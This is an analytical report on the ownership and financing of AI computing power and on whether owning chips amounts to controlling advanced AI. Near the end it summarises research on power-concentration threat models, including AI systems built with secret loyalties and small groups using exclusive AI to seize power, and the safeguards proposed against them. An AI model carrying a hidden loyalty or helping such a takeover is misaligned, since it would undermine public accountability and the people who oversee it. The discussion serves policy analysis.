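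At the end of each lease, Meta can leave some or all of the buildings, and the venture then looks for a new tenant or a buyer. If a building is worth less than a guaranteed amount, and certain other conditions apply, Meta pays the difference. The guarantee covers the first 16 years and starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus, then declines. Meta calculates that it could lose at most $46 billion on Hyperion, made up of the guarantee, the first leases, its stake and the money it still has to contribute.

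Lenders therefore depend mainly on Meta's ability to pay, and much less on the resale price of data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that Meta will eventually have to renew the leases or honour the guarantee, yet neither obligation is on its balance sheet. He estimates that the interest rate on Hyperion's bonds is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own, which adds over $5 billion in interest. He thinks Meta accepts this cost to protect its credit rating and its share price, because investors value it as a software company.

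Meta left the venture off its balance sheet on the grounds that it does not control the venture. Accounting rules require a company to include a venture like this in its accounts if it has power over the activities that matter most to the venture's economic performance. Meta concluded that those activities were finding new tenants and selling buildings, and that it did not direct them. Its auditor, EY, listed this judgement as a "key audit matter", according to GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). But the venture needs a new tenant only if Meta leaves, and until then Meta occupies the buildings and decides how to use them.

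By July 2026 Meta planned to expand its Louisiana site to five gigawatts and spend $50 billion (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). That month Meta (2026) announced a similar venture with BlackRock in El Paso, Texas, again with an 80/20 ownership split, four-year leases and a guarantee. The one-gigawatt campus will cost about $14 billion, and BlackRock's side is borrowing $12.5 billion. BlackRock has less than 3 per cent of the votes at Meta, but its funds will own most of this campus. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes such arrangements as "shadow borrowing".

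### Loans secured on chips

CoreWeave uses its chips and its customers' contracts as collateral, which lenders can take if it stops paying. It typically signs a contract with a customer, then borrows in stages to buy the equipment and repays the loan with the customer's payments.

| Date | Loan | Customers behind it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | OpenAI | – |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | One contract | Rated A3; benchmark rate plus 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed |
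| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two contracts | Rated Ba2 and BB+ |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Many contracts, averaging three years | Benchmark rate plus 5.5 points |

The July 2025 and May 2026 rows come from CoreWeave (2025) and CoreWeave (2026). Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the March loan, called it the first loan of its kind to be rated investment-grade, meaning that rating agencies considered default unlikely. The interest rates are from Converge Digest's *CoreWeave secures $8.5B for AI cloud expansion*, which also describes the loan as non-recourse, so if CoreWeave stops paying, lenders can claim the chips and contracts but not the company's other property.

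The August loan was riskier for lenders because it lasts about five years, while the contracts behind it lasted three years on average, according to CoreWeave (2026). Lenders are betting that CoreWeave can rent out three-year-old chips for the remaining two years. They charged a margin over the benchmark rate that was 3.25 percentage points higher than on the floating-rate part of the March loan, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). That adds $32.5 million a year in interest for every $1 billion borrowed. Airlines have financed aircraft in a similar way for decades, but Van Nieuwerburgh notes that AI chips go out of date much sooner.

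These loans give lenders a right to interest and repayment, a claim on the collateral, and covenants, which are promises that limit what the borrower may do. For example, CoreWeave must offer to buy back its bonds due in 2030 at 101 per cent of their face value if control of the company changes. None of these rights lets a lender choose what the equipment runs. When CoreWeave borrowed to buy equipment for OpenAI, OpenAI still decided what to run on it. Lenders who seized chips after a default could sell them or rent them to somebody else. But the customer's payments are usually worth more than used chips, so lenders would have a strong reason to let the customer's work continue.

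Lenders have more influence before the chips arrive. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that a project's access to outside money depends on the credit of the company that has contracted for the computing power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic lack the credit standing of the hyperscalers. A laboratory may therefore need a financially stronger company to sign a contract or guarantee payment, as Broadcom did for a $35 billion loan package that helped Anthropic lease Google's TPUs. Lenders also set the interest rates at which companies borrow to expand. Meta has had to offer more than 7 per cent a year on some debt, and riskier cloud companies more than 9 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026).

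In some deals, investors own the chips as well. In October 2025 xAI announced an investment vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips with about $7.5 billion of equity and $12.5 billion of debt and lease them to xAI for five years. Epoch AI attributes jointly owned chips like these to the technology company. xAI had only 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so counting all of it as investor-owned would barely change the overall split of ownership.

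Crux AI, a cloud company that Blackstone and Alphabet announced in May 2026, is a clearer case of financial ownership. Blackstone is providing the first $5 billion of equity, and ten banks are lending $22 billion to buy TPUs, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, BX Stock In Focus*. Crux plans to have 500 megawatts running by 2027. At the ratio of chips to power in Anthropic's TPU order, that would be about 700,000 H100e, or 1.3 per cent of the world total expected at the end of 2026. In December, Meta was close to renting three-quarters of that capacity, according to *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Meta would then decide what most of the chips are used for, although Blackstone would have a large stake in them.

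These lenders include private credit funds, pension funds, insurers and banks, and most are not stock-market investors. The Federal Reserve found that the largest American bank groups had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, financing vehicles and electricity companies. If demand for AI disappoints, these institutions will share the losses, although they have no say in how the laboratories use the computers.

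### Investors as landlords

Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers to need $2.9 trillion for extra computing power between 2025 and 2028, with outside investors providing more than half. Hyperscalers spend much of their own money on servers, while outside lenders mostly finance buildings and power supplies. Outside investors' share of the buildings is therefore likely to be much larger than their share of the chips.

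In July 2026 a group of investors completed its purchase of Aligned Data Centers, valuing the company at about $40 billion including debt. The buyers were BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, and the AI Infrastructure Partnership (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners, MGX, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the partnership, according to Kirkland & Ellis' announcement of the deal, *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025). Its main financial backers include Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, according to InforCapital's *Macquarie to sell Aligned Data Centers for $40B*. The investors behind the purchase therefore include governments and technology companies as well as financial firms.

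Aligned designs, builds and operates data centres for hyperscalers, neoclouds and other businesses. It has 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, including planned sites, according to Capacity's *AIP, MGX and BlackRock's GIP complete $40bn acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). The investors who bought all its shares acquired its land, buildings and leases, but not the tenants' servers.

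Blackstone made a similar purchase in 2021, when it bought the data-centre company QTS for about $10 billion. QTS's 921-megawatt campus near Richmond, Virginia, ranks third among operating data centres in Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America*. QTS does not name the tenants, but Cleanview identified Meta and Microsoft from 774 local permits. The five buildings Meta rents there have about 250 megawatts, almost as much as the campus Meta owns next door. Meta can use both sites for the same kinds of work, so ownership is a poor guide to what either one does.

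Blackstone says its leases typically last 15 to 20 years, which leaves a landlord few chances to change tenants. Some leases also pass nearly all the running costs to the tenant. Oracle, for example, has leased a whole 974-megawatt campus in Michigan from a vehicle that Blackstone and the developer Related Digital set up, and pays taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent. The vehicle's $14 billion of debt, which KBRA rated BBB, depends on Oracle's guarantee. The landlord can collect rent, enforce the lease and choose the next tenant, but it has no access to the software on Oracle's servers.

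### Trading firms, hedge funds and banks

Financial firms that run their own computers choose what to run on them. XTX Markets, a London-based algorithmic trading firm, uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments and trades about $250 billion a day. It says it has more than 25,000 GPUs in its research cluster and about 300 employees, or more than 80 GPUs per employee.

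XTX does not say which GPUs it has, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Financial trading firm XTX to open data center in Finland*, so its total in H100e depends on which models they are.

| If all 25,000 chips were | H100e | Share of 53 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100s, from 2020 | 7,900 | 0.015% |
| H100s, from 2022 | 25,000 | 0.05% |
| Blackwells, from 2024 | 62,500 | 0.12% |

XTX is also building five data centres in Kajaani, Finland. The first has 22.5 megawatts for computing equipment, according to Datacenter Forum's *XTX Markets plans large scale data centre project in Finland*. It could hold about 27,000 H100e of Blackwell chips, based on the power needs that Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI's hardware. Five data centres of that size would hold about 135,000 H100e, or 0.25 per cent of the world total at the end of 2026.

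High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, acquired about 10,000 A100 chips (roughly 3,200 H100e) before American export rules stopped their sale to China. It later founded the AI company DeepSeek. A hedge fund that owns chips can switch them from trading to language models, but one that has only lent money against chips cannot.

Other trading firms and banks seldom publish comparable figures, but a generous assumption gives a rough upper limit. XTX's claim that its computing resources are unrivalled in the trading industry is advertising, but it suggests that few competitors have many more chips. If fifty financial firms each had 25,000 H100s, they would own 1.25 million H100e, or about 2.4 per cent of the world total. Counts of AI chips leave out the large numbers of ordinary servers that banks run for payments and accounts. Some banks also rent AI chips. CoreWeave's August loan, for example, is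 partly backed by contracts with financial services companies.

Financial firms themselves own and run a very small share of the world's AI computing power. But a few tens of thousands of chips may be enough to give one trading firm the kind of advantage over its competitors that Lanier described.

### Cryptocurrency miners

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's shared ledger. A mining machine combines the batch's data with a trial number, runs the result twice through a scrambling formula called SHA-256, and checks whether the output is below a target. If it isn't, the machine changes the number and tries again. Each attempt is called a hash, and a modern machine makes hundreds of trillions of them per second.

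The chips in these machines can only compute hashes. Their circuits carry out one fixed sequence of additions, bit shifts and logical comparisons, and they need almost no memory. Training or running an AI model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers fetched from fast memory. A hashing chip has no circuits for those multiplications, cannot store a model and cannot be reprogrammed, so it counts as zero H100e.

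If Bitcoin mining were counted, miners would appear to own nearly all the world's computing power, even though their machines can't be used to answer a question or translate a sentence. In late 2025 the Bitcoin network computed about a billion trillion hashes per second, each taking several thousand elementary steps. At 4,000 steps per hash, that is 4,000 billion TOPS, or 25 times the central estimate for all the world's AI chips, phones, PCs, graphics cards and consoles combined.

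Miners of some other currencies used ordinary graphics cards, which can run AI. Ethereum was the largest of these currencies until it stopped using mining in 2022. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner and moved its graphics cards to other work.

Bitcoin miners can't do that, but their sites have the land and large electricity connections that AI companies need. CleanSpark, a Bitcoin miner, has leased a 175-megawatt AI campus in Sandersville, Georgia, to a Meta subsidiary for 20 years, according to Asianet Newsable's *CleanSpark Discloses Meta As Georgia AI Data Center Tenant* (2026). CleanSpark expects about $6.6 billion in rent, which Meta guarantees. In September 2026 it planned to borrow $2.2 billion, mainly to finish construction. The loan comes to $12.7 million per megawatt, close to the $13 million that Hyperion's buildings cost, so CleanSpark seems to save little on the building itself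 by having been a miner.

CleanSpark controls more than 1.8 gigawatts of capacity in the United States. If it converted all of that capacity and tenants filled the buildings with Blackwell chips, the sites would hold about 2.1 million H100e, or 4 per cent of the world total at the end of 2026. The tenants would decide what ran there.

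## Whether owning computing power means controlling advanced AI

People who worry about who owns computing power are usually worried about who will control AI. The argument connecting the two has three premises.

1. The most capable AI needs very large amounts of computing power.
2. A few organisations own most of that computing power.
3. An owner can withhold computing power or direct what it does.
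4. Those few owners therefore control the most capable AI.

The chip data support the claim about a few organisations, since five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The other two premises are partly true. The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because an owner can stop a laboratory's work by cutting off its chips without acquiring its models.

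### How a lead in chips becomes a lead in AI

The computing power used to train a frontier model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. This growth reflects how much computing power developers think they need, but they could be wrong.

Comparing the United States with China is a better test, because American export rules have kept Chinese laboratories short of chips but not of talent. The Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin. Yet every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4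 to 14 months, on an index that combines many tests.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains IFP's estimate of how far ahead their advantage in chips should put American laboratories. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on past gains in capability from computing power, the Americans should be about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months by training on the outputs of American models, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured.

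A simplified calculation helps explain how a ratio of chips turns into a number of months. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's chips reaches the leader's present level when growth in its own chips and better training methods have together made up the factor of 16. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. An older forecast by the Washington think tank CNAS was that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. Together these rates give a 12-fold improvement a year, so the time needed is

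log 16 ÷ log 12 = 1.1 years

or about 13 months. The close match is partly luck, because cheaper chips contribute to both rates.

In this calculation, the lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. Errors in the ratio therefore change the result fairly little, which is useful because estimates of it differ a lot. About 13.6 million H100e were in the United States at the end of 2025, and Chinese users could access about 2.8 million, a ratio of 5 to 1. Parrack (2026) estimates 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought. At three and a quarter months per doubling, the American lead before any copying would be 7.5 months at 5 to 1, 10 months at 9 to 1 and 13 months at 16 to 1.

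IFP's figures aren't fully consistent. In an August 2026 report, IFP gave the United States a 10-fold advantage and a lead of about 8 months, and cited an industry estimate that stopping the copying would add about 7 more. The lead would then be about 15 months from a 10-fold advantage, longer than the 13 months from a 16-fold one. The estimates are probably accurate to within several months.

The two countries also differ in revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, and revenue pays for engineers and data as well as hardware. Chinese laboratories may make up for their shortage of chips with cleverer methods, but Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas could close a tenfold gap in computing power. A laboratory that learns a rival's method on the day of release still needs about three months to train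 a new model, while the rival keeps working.

Computing power explains much less about the order of the leading American laboratories. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the top public model on a widely used ranking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic, a lead that would be worth less than two months at the rate above, and Anthropic has added a great deal of capacity since. Better research or a luckier release date can easily outweigh a difference of that size. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own about 35 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but their main role in the leading models is supplying chips to the laboratories that build them.

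Computing power matters most for running a model at scale. DeepSeek admitted that it could not offer its V4 Pro model to most customers because it lacked the chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that export controls affect a single training run much less than a whole industry. A company with a ninth of a rival's chips might train a model only 10 months behind, but can run only a ninth as many copies of a model that needs the same hardware. If AI systems come to do much of the economy's work, the number of copies could matter more than a few months' difference in quality.

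### Copies, open models and falling costs

Chinese laboratories close part of the gap through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The part of training that takes the most computing power is now reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its successes. American firms use more than half of their computing power for such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Distillation works because a rival that collects the finished answers can skip much of this trial and error. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. DeepSeek had full access to the stronger model, so a rival working through a commercial service would probably gain less.

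Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest it. By Anthropic's early figures, this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But customers who use a model to write software have to see its code and the tools it uses, and as ChinaTalk points out, a rival can test the code and train on what works. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

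Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times article that carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's figure. Both estimates are uncertain because nobody has observed Chinese laboratories working without access to American models.

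A laboratory pays for its chips by selling access to its models, but that access helps competitors copy the models through distillation. A laboratory can protect a model completely only by keeping it inside the company.

Open-weight models weaken the owners' position further, because anyone can download and run them on any suitable hardware. Since January 2026 the best of them have been four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. One of the best is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, according to CFR. The White House said that Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand, and IFP adds that Moonshot reached them through a cloud service. If so, Moonshot trained the model without owning the chips.

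The gap may have widened since then. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, after the United States restricted the rental of chips to Chinese firms and American laboratories tightened their defences. Zhipu AI, one of the main Chinese developers, reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Even so, rivals take months, not years, to match a given ability.

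CNAS forecast that rising costs may leave only a few companies at the frontier, while the falling cost of older capabilities spreads them quickly. Owners of large amounts of computing power can therefore expect to have each new advance to themselves, but only for a short time. For some purposes a short time is enough. IFP estimated in August that by the end of 2026 Chinese organisations would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. That gave defenders about four months to repair the flaws such a model could find.

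### What an owner can withhold

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computing power is easier to control than the other things AI needs. The paper is mainly about governments, but its reasons apply to private owners too.

Computing power is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off heat. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that others cannot use while one person does, whereas a dataset or an algorithm can spread by copying. It is also quantifiable, because anyone with access to the records can check the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run. Sastry and colleagues add that only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so a regulator has few to monitor.

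Each of these properties has limits. Smugglers have moved several hundred thousand H100e into China. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a given ability requires, so a rule based on quantity becomes less effective each year. Most importantly, counting the chips in use does not reveal what they are computing. A cloud company knows how many chips Anthropic rents from it and for how many hours, but needs further access to learn whether they are training a new model or answering customers' requests. Engineers have proposed devices and software that would let a data centre prove what kind of computing it has done without exposing secrets. According to IFP, most of these are not yet working prototypes.

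An owner can therefore withhold computing power much more easily than it can direct how a tenant uses it. It can refuse to renew a contract, decline to sell more capacity or, after a serious breach, stop the service. Its influence over a tenant with several suppliers depends on how much of the tenant's capacity it provides, how much notice it must give and how easily the tenant can find a replacement.

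SpaceX's right to end its contract with Anthropic at short notice from early 2027 is the best example of an owner with real leverage. The full rent is about $37 billion a year, about half of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in the year to September 2027. SpaceX's capacity is expensive, so its share of Anthropic's computing power must be smaller. If it were a third, losing it would set Anthropic's research back by about two months, at three and a quarter months per doubling. Customers whose requests run on SpaceX's chips would notice much sooner.

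The shortage of chips strengthens SpaceX's bargaining position. Memory makers had sold all their 2026 output in advance, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had orders for three times as much of its newest capacity as it could supply, according to IFP. A tenant that lost a data centre in such a market would struggle to replace it, while the owner could soon find another tenant. In a glut, tenants would have the advantage.

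Cutting Anthropic off entirely would be far harder. Its seven largest named suppliers would all have to act, and several of them compete with one another. Google and Amazon would break their contracts and damage their own investments. A cloud company that cut off one laboratory for its own advantage would also frighten its other customers. A small business that keeps its data and software with a single cloud provider is much more exposed than a laboratory that pays billions of dollars a year.

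Google, Meta and SpaceX each own both chips and a laboratory that uses them, so their managers can decide what a model is for and keep it inside the company. For these three companies, owning computing power does mean controlling the AI built with it, and the founders' votes give that control to very few people.

Elsewhere the laboratory has most of the control over a finished model. It holds the weights, the long list of numbers that make up the model, and can copy them to another supplier's data centre. It chooses the price, the customers and the requests the model will refuse. But its hold on the weights is less secure than its contracts suggest, because IFP warns that AI companies cannot yet prevent well-equipped states from stealing them. A thief would need only enough chips to run the model, a small fraction of the number used to create it.

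### Nvidia, TSMC and ASML

The owners of AI chips depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs the largest share of the chips, and TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading American designs, including Google's and Amazon's. TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML has ever made them, according to the AI Futures Project.

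The HHI is the sum of squared market shares, so it is at least the square of the largest share. The largest share at each stage of the supply chain therefore gives a minimum HHI for that stage.

| Stage | Largest company | Its share | Lowest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning AI chips, end of 2025 | Google | 25% | 625 |
| Designing them, by computing power shipped in the second quarter of 2026 | Nvidia | 62.5% | 3,906 |
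| Making leading-edge chips | TSMC | almost 90% | about 8,000 |
| Making extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |

The actual HHI for ownership is between 1,238 and 1,338, so chip design is at least three times as concentrated as chip ownership, and manufacturing at least six times. Memory is concentrated as well. SK Hynix and Micron make close to 80 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Samsung makes most of the rest.

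Owners of computing power control the chips they already have but depend on suppliers for new ones. This would favour owners in a mature industry, but about 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 will have been on sale for less than a year. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a company that could not buy new chips would lose more than 60 per cent of its share in 12 months.

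In a shortage, suppliers also decide which companies can grow. In late 2025, TSMC reportedly could not give Google, already the world's largest owner of AI chips, all the advanced packaging capacity it wanted. Advanced packaging is the step that joins a processor to its memory. Nvidia has booked more than half of TSMC's packaging output for 2026. In March it reportedly moved production from the H200, an older chip intended for China, to its newest models for American customers. It also reportedly cancelled new gaming graphics cards for 2026, the first such gap in nearly 30 years, so that more memory could go to AI chips. IFP collected these reports to show how closely these products compete for the same factories.

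Nvidia, however, has little control over a chip after selling it. It cannot choose what the buyer computes, and its biggest customers are developing their own chips. TSMC and ASML are harder to avoid, but they are even further from AI itself. TSMC makes chips for competing companies, and ASML sells machines to chip makers. Either could do enormous damage by stopping deliveries, but neither could change what a particular model does without the help of several other companies.

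### What governments have stopped

States have made the most successful use of chips as a means of control. The American government restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, which also produce such equipment, adopted similar rules, and Taiwan and South Korea have imposed controls with some loopholes, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. Without these controls, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips.

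The controls on equipment have had the largest effect. The United States can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, according to IFP, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026. The American advantage in access to computing power is much smaller, at about 10-fold. IFP says China adds to its own production through approved sales, smuggling, chips that foreign factories may have made for disguised Chinese customers, and capacity rented in other countries.

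The US and Chinese governments can also limit what chip makers sell. Nvidia, the world's leading chip designer, needed approval from both to sell its H200 chips to China. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering licences for sales of up to half the volume shipped to American customers. IFP estimated that this could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could make for itself in the year. By early March Nvidia had made about 250,000 of them, then stopped while it waited for import approval from Beijing.

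Governments have also overruled owners on who could use chips that were already running. When the United States restricted rentals to Chinese firms in November 2026, data centres in Asia could not lawfully rent the chips they owned to willing customers. Bloomberg reported spare capacity in the region, according to Tom's Hardware.

Host countries have some power too. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the countries that host AI data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. Its financial model supports the narrower claim that a government can impose large costs on a builder by delaying permits or grid connections. In the model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. But Thailand's position as host did not decide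 whether Moonshot could use the chips there. American export rules had more influence.

Opinions differ on how long such controls can last. Anthropic argues that closing the gaps in the rules and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, but it competes with the Chinese laboratories that those measures would hold back. IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the computing advantage above 100-fold and, with measures against copying, might extend the lead to over two years. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, expects restrictions to gain only a few years, because China has the money and talent to develop its own chip industry. A two-year lead in AI and a delay of several years in chip making would both be temporary, so the disagreement is largely about how much a temporary lead is worth.

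### Whether a few owners could gain lasting power

A temporary lead matters a great deal if the leader can make it permanent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most developed version of this argument. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and police, who could refuse. Advanced AI could remove that protection by doing the work of those people.

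"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then install in armies and ministries. Or a few people could have exclusive access to much better AI for planning, hacking and persuasion than anyone else has. Owning chips matters most for the third, because running millions of copies of a model requires a large share of the world's computing power. Building in a secret loyalty requires access to the training process, which the owner of the computers a laboratory rents normally does not have.

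IFP also lists concentration of power as a risk of automating AI research. A company might keep its best systems private and use them to build better ones, widening the gap between its internal and public models. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could fully automate such research by 2028. More chips would then let a company run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, an argument Parrack makes about national advantages. IFP calls these risks speculative but thinks policymakers should take them seriously.

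Companies may already hold a less dramatic form of power, which Marciniak (2026) calls private governance in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of research and legal materials on human rights in the European Union. A company's contracts and technical choices can set conditions for people who can't negotiate them, such as what research they may do on a platform or when they lose an account. Concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights, but the risk to rights is greatest when people need the service, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them.

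Anthropic's relationship with Google meets some of these conditions, since Anthropic needs the chips and could not replace them quickly. But Anthropic also has a detailed contract, lawyers and other suppliers. A university group's reliance on computing time donated by one cloud company might meet all four. Marciniak uses examples from different countries and industries and does not try to measure how much harm concentration causes, so his conditions are more useful for finding problem cases than for showing how common they are.

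Competition, government power and companies' dependence on others are reasons to think existing checks will hold. No company owns much more than a quarter of the world's AI chips, and the leading laboratories are close enough in ability that a product from one can take customers from another within weeks. Open-weight models make most abilities available to others within months. Governments can block sales, impose licences, investigate companies and tax them, and they have already restricted whom a chip owner can serve. The US government also restricted the release of Claude Mythos. A company that tried to turn its computing power into political power would depend on land, electricity and supply lines that others control.

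Each of these checks has a weakness. Competition and open models work only while rivals stay close behind. The delay of four to nine months could grow if automated research allowed a leader to pull away, and even the current delay might be long enough for an attack on an unprepared opponent. Governments work as a check only if they remain accountable themselves, and Davidson and colleagues worry as much about heads of state as about chief executives. A national project that combined the chips of several companies would replace five competing owners with one.

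The main disagreement is about how fast AI research will progress. As long as each gain in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, a company with twice as many chips as its rival has a lead of a few months, and the rival can catch up. If AI systems that do research help their owner improve them faster and faster, the same advantage could produce a lead that keeps growing. Current data on the gap between companies fit the first case but cannot rule out the second, because nobody has yet fully automated AI research.

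### Which remedies fit which premise

Proposals to reduce the power of large owners address different parts of the argument, and some of them would strengthen another part.

| Part of the argument | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI needs huge computing power | Public computing for research, open models | Public machines are small |
| Few organisations own it | Merger control and competition law | Suppliers are more concentrated than owners |
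| Owners can withhold it | Easier switching, fair notice, independent review | Shortages leave few alternatives |
| Owners therefore control AI | Outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, shared approval of dangerous uses | Nobody can yet reliably verify what chips are computing |

Public computing can be useful without matching the largest companies. At three and a quarter months per doubling, a public laboratory with a quarter of OpenAI's chips would be about six and a half months behind. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. A quarter of that is about 435,000, roughly three times the combined total of the seven largest public machines. A government could afford that many chips, but it would have to devote them to one purpose for months, compete with companies for staff, and keep buying more, since the companies' capacity is growing several-fold each year.

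Communities of researchers can also share resources without a company or a ministry in charge. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, collects examples, including BigScience, a collaboration that used time on public supercomputers to train openly licensed language models. He builds on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries under rules they made themselves. Computing power is harder to share than a dataset, because two people can't use the same chip at full speed at once, and Garrido-Merchán counts its shortage among the main obstacles. Such groups seem better suited to examining powerful models, or adapting open ones, than to competing to build the most advanced ones.

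Marciniak wants competition policy combined with interoperability (the ability of different companies' systems to work together), a voice for workers and an enforceable right to have decisions reviewed. These measures would help businesses and researchers who depend on one provider. They would do little about a company such as Google, which both owns the chips and develops the model, because there is no contract between owner and developer to regulate.

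For companies like that, the safeguards have to apply to the laboratory. Davidson and colleagues propose that outsiders examine AI systems for secret loyalties, that several parties have access to the most powerful capabilities, and that developers train their systems to refuse to help anyone seize power. IFP recommends that Congress require AI companies to report on the automation of their research and protect employees who raise concerns. Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware that would need several parties' consent before it could run certain dangerous work, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons. They also warn that badly designed controls on computing power could invade privacy and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs them.

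IFP wants American chip makers to identify their customers and the government to keep a registry of chips. This would help to detect smuggling and to verify any future agreement to limit AI development. It would also give one government detailed knowledge of where the world's AI hardware is, so checks on how officials used the registry would matter as much as the registry itself.

The sharpest conflict is over distillation. IFP, Anthropic and many American officials want to stop this copying because it helps China catch up, but it also lets smaller American developers stay close to the leaders. The estimates above suggest that if the leading laboratories prevented it entirely, their lead over rivals with far fewer chips would roughly double.
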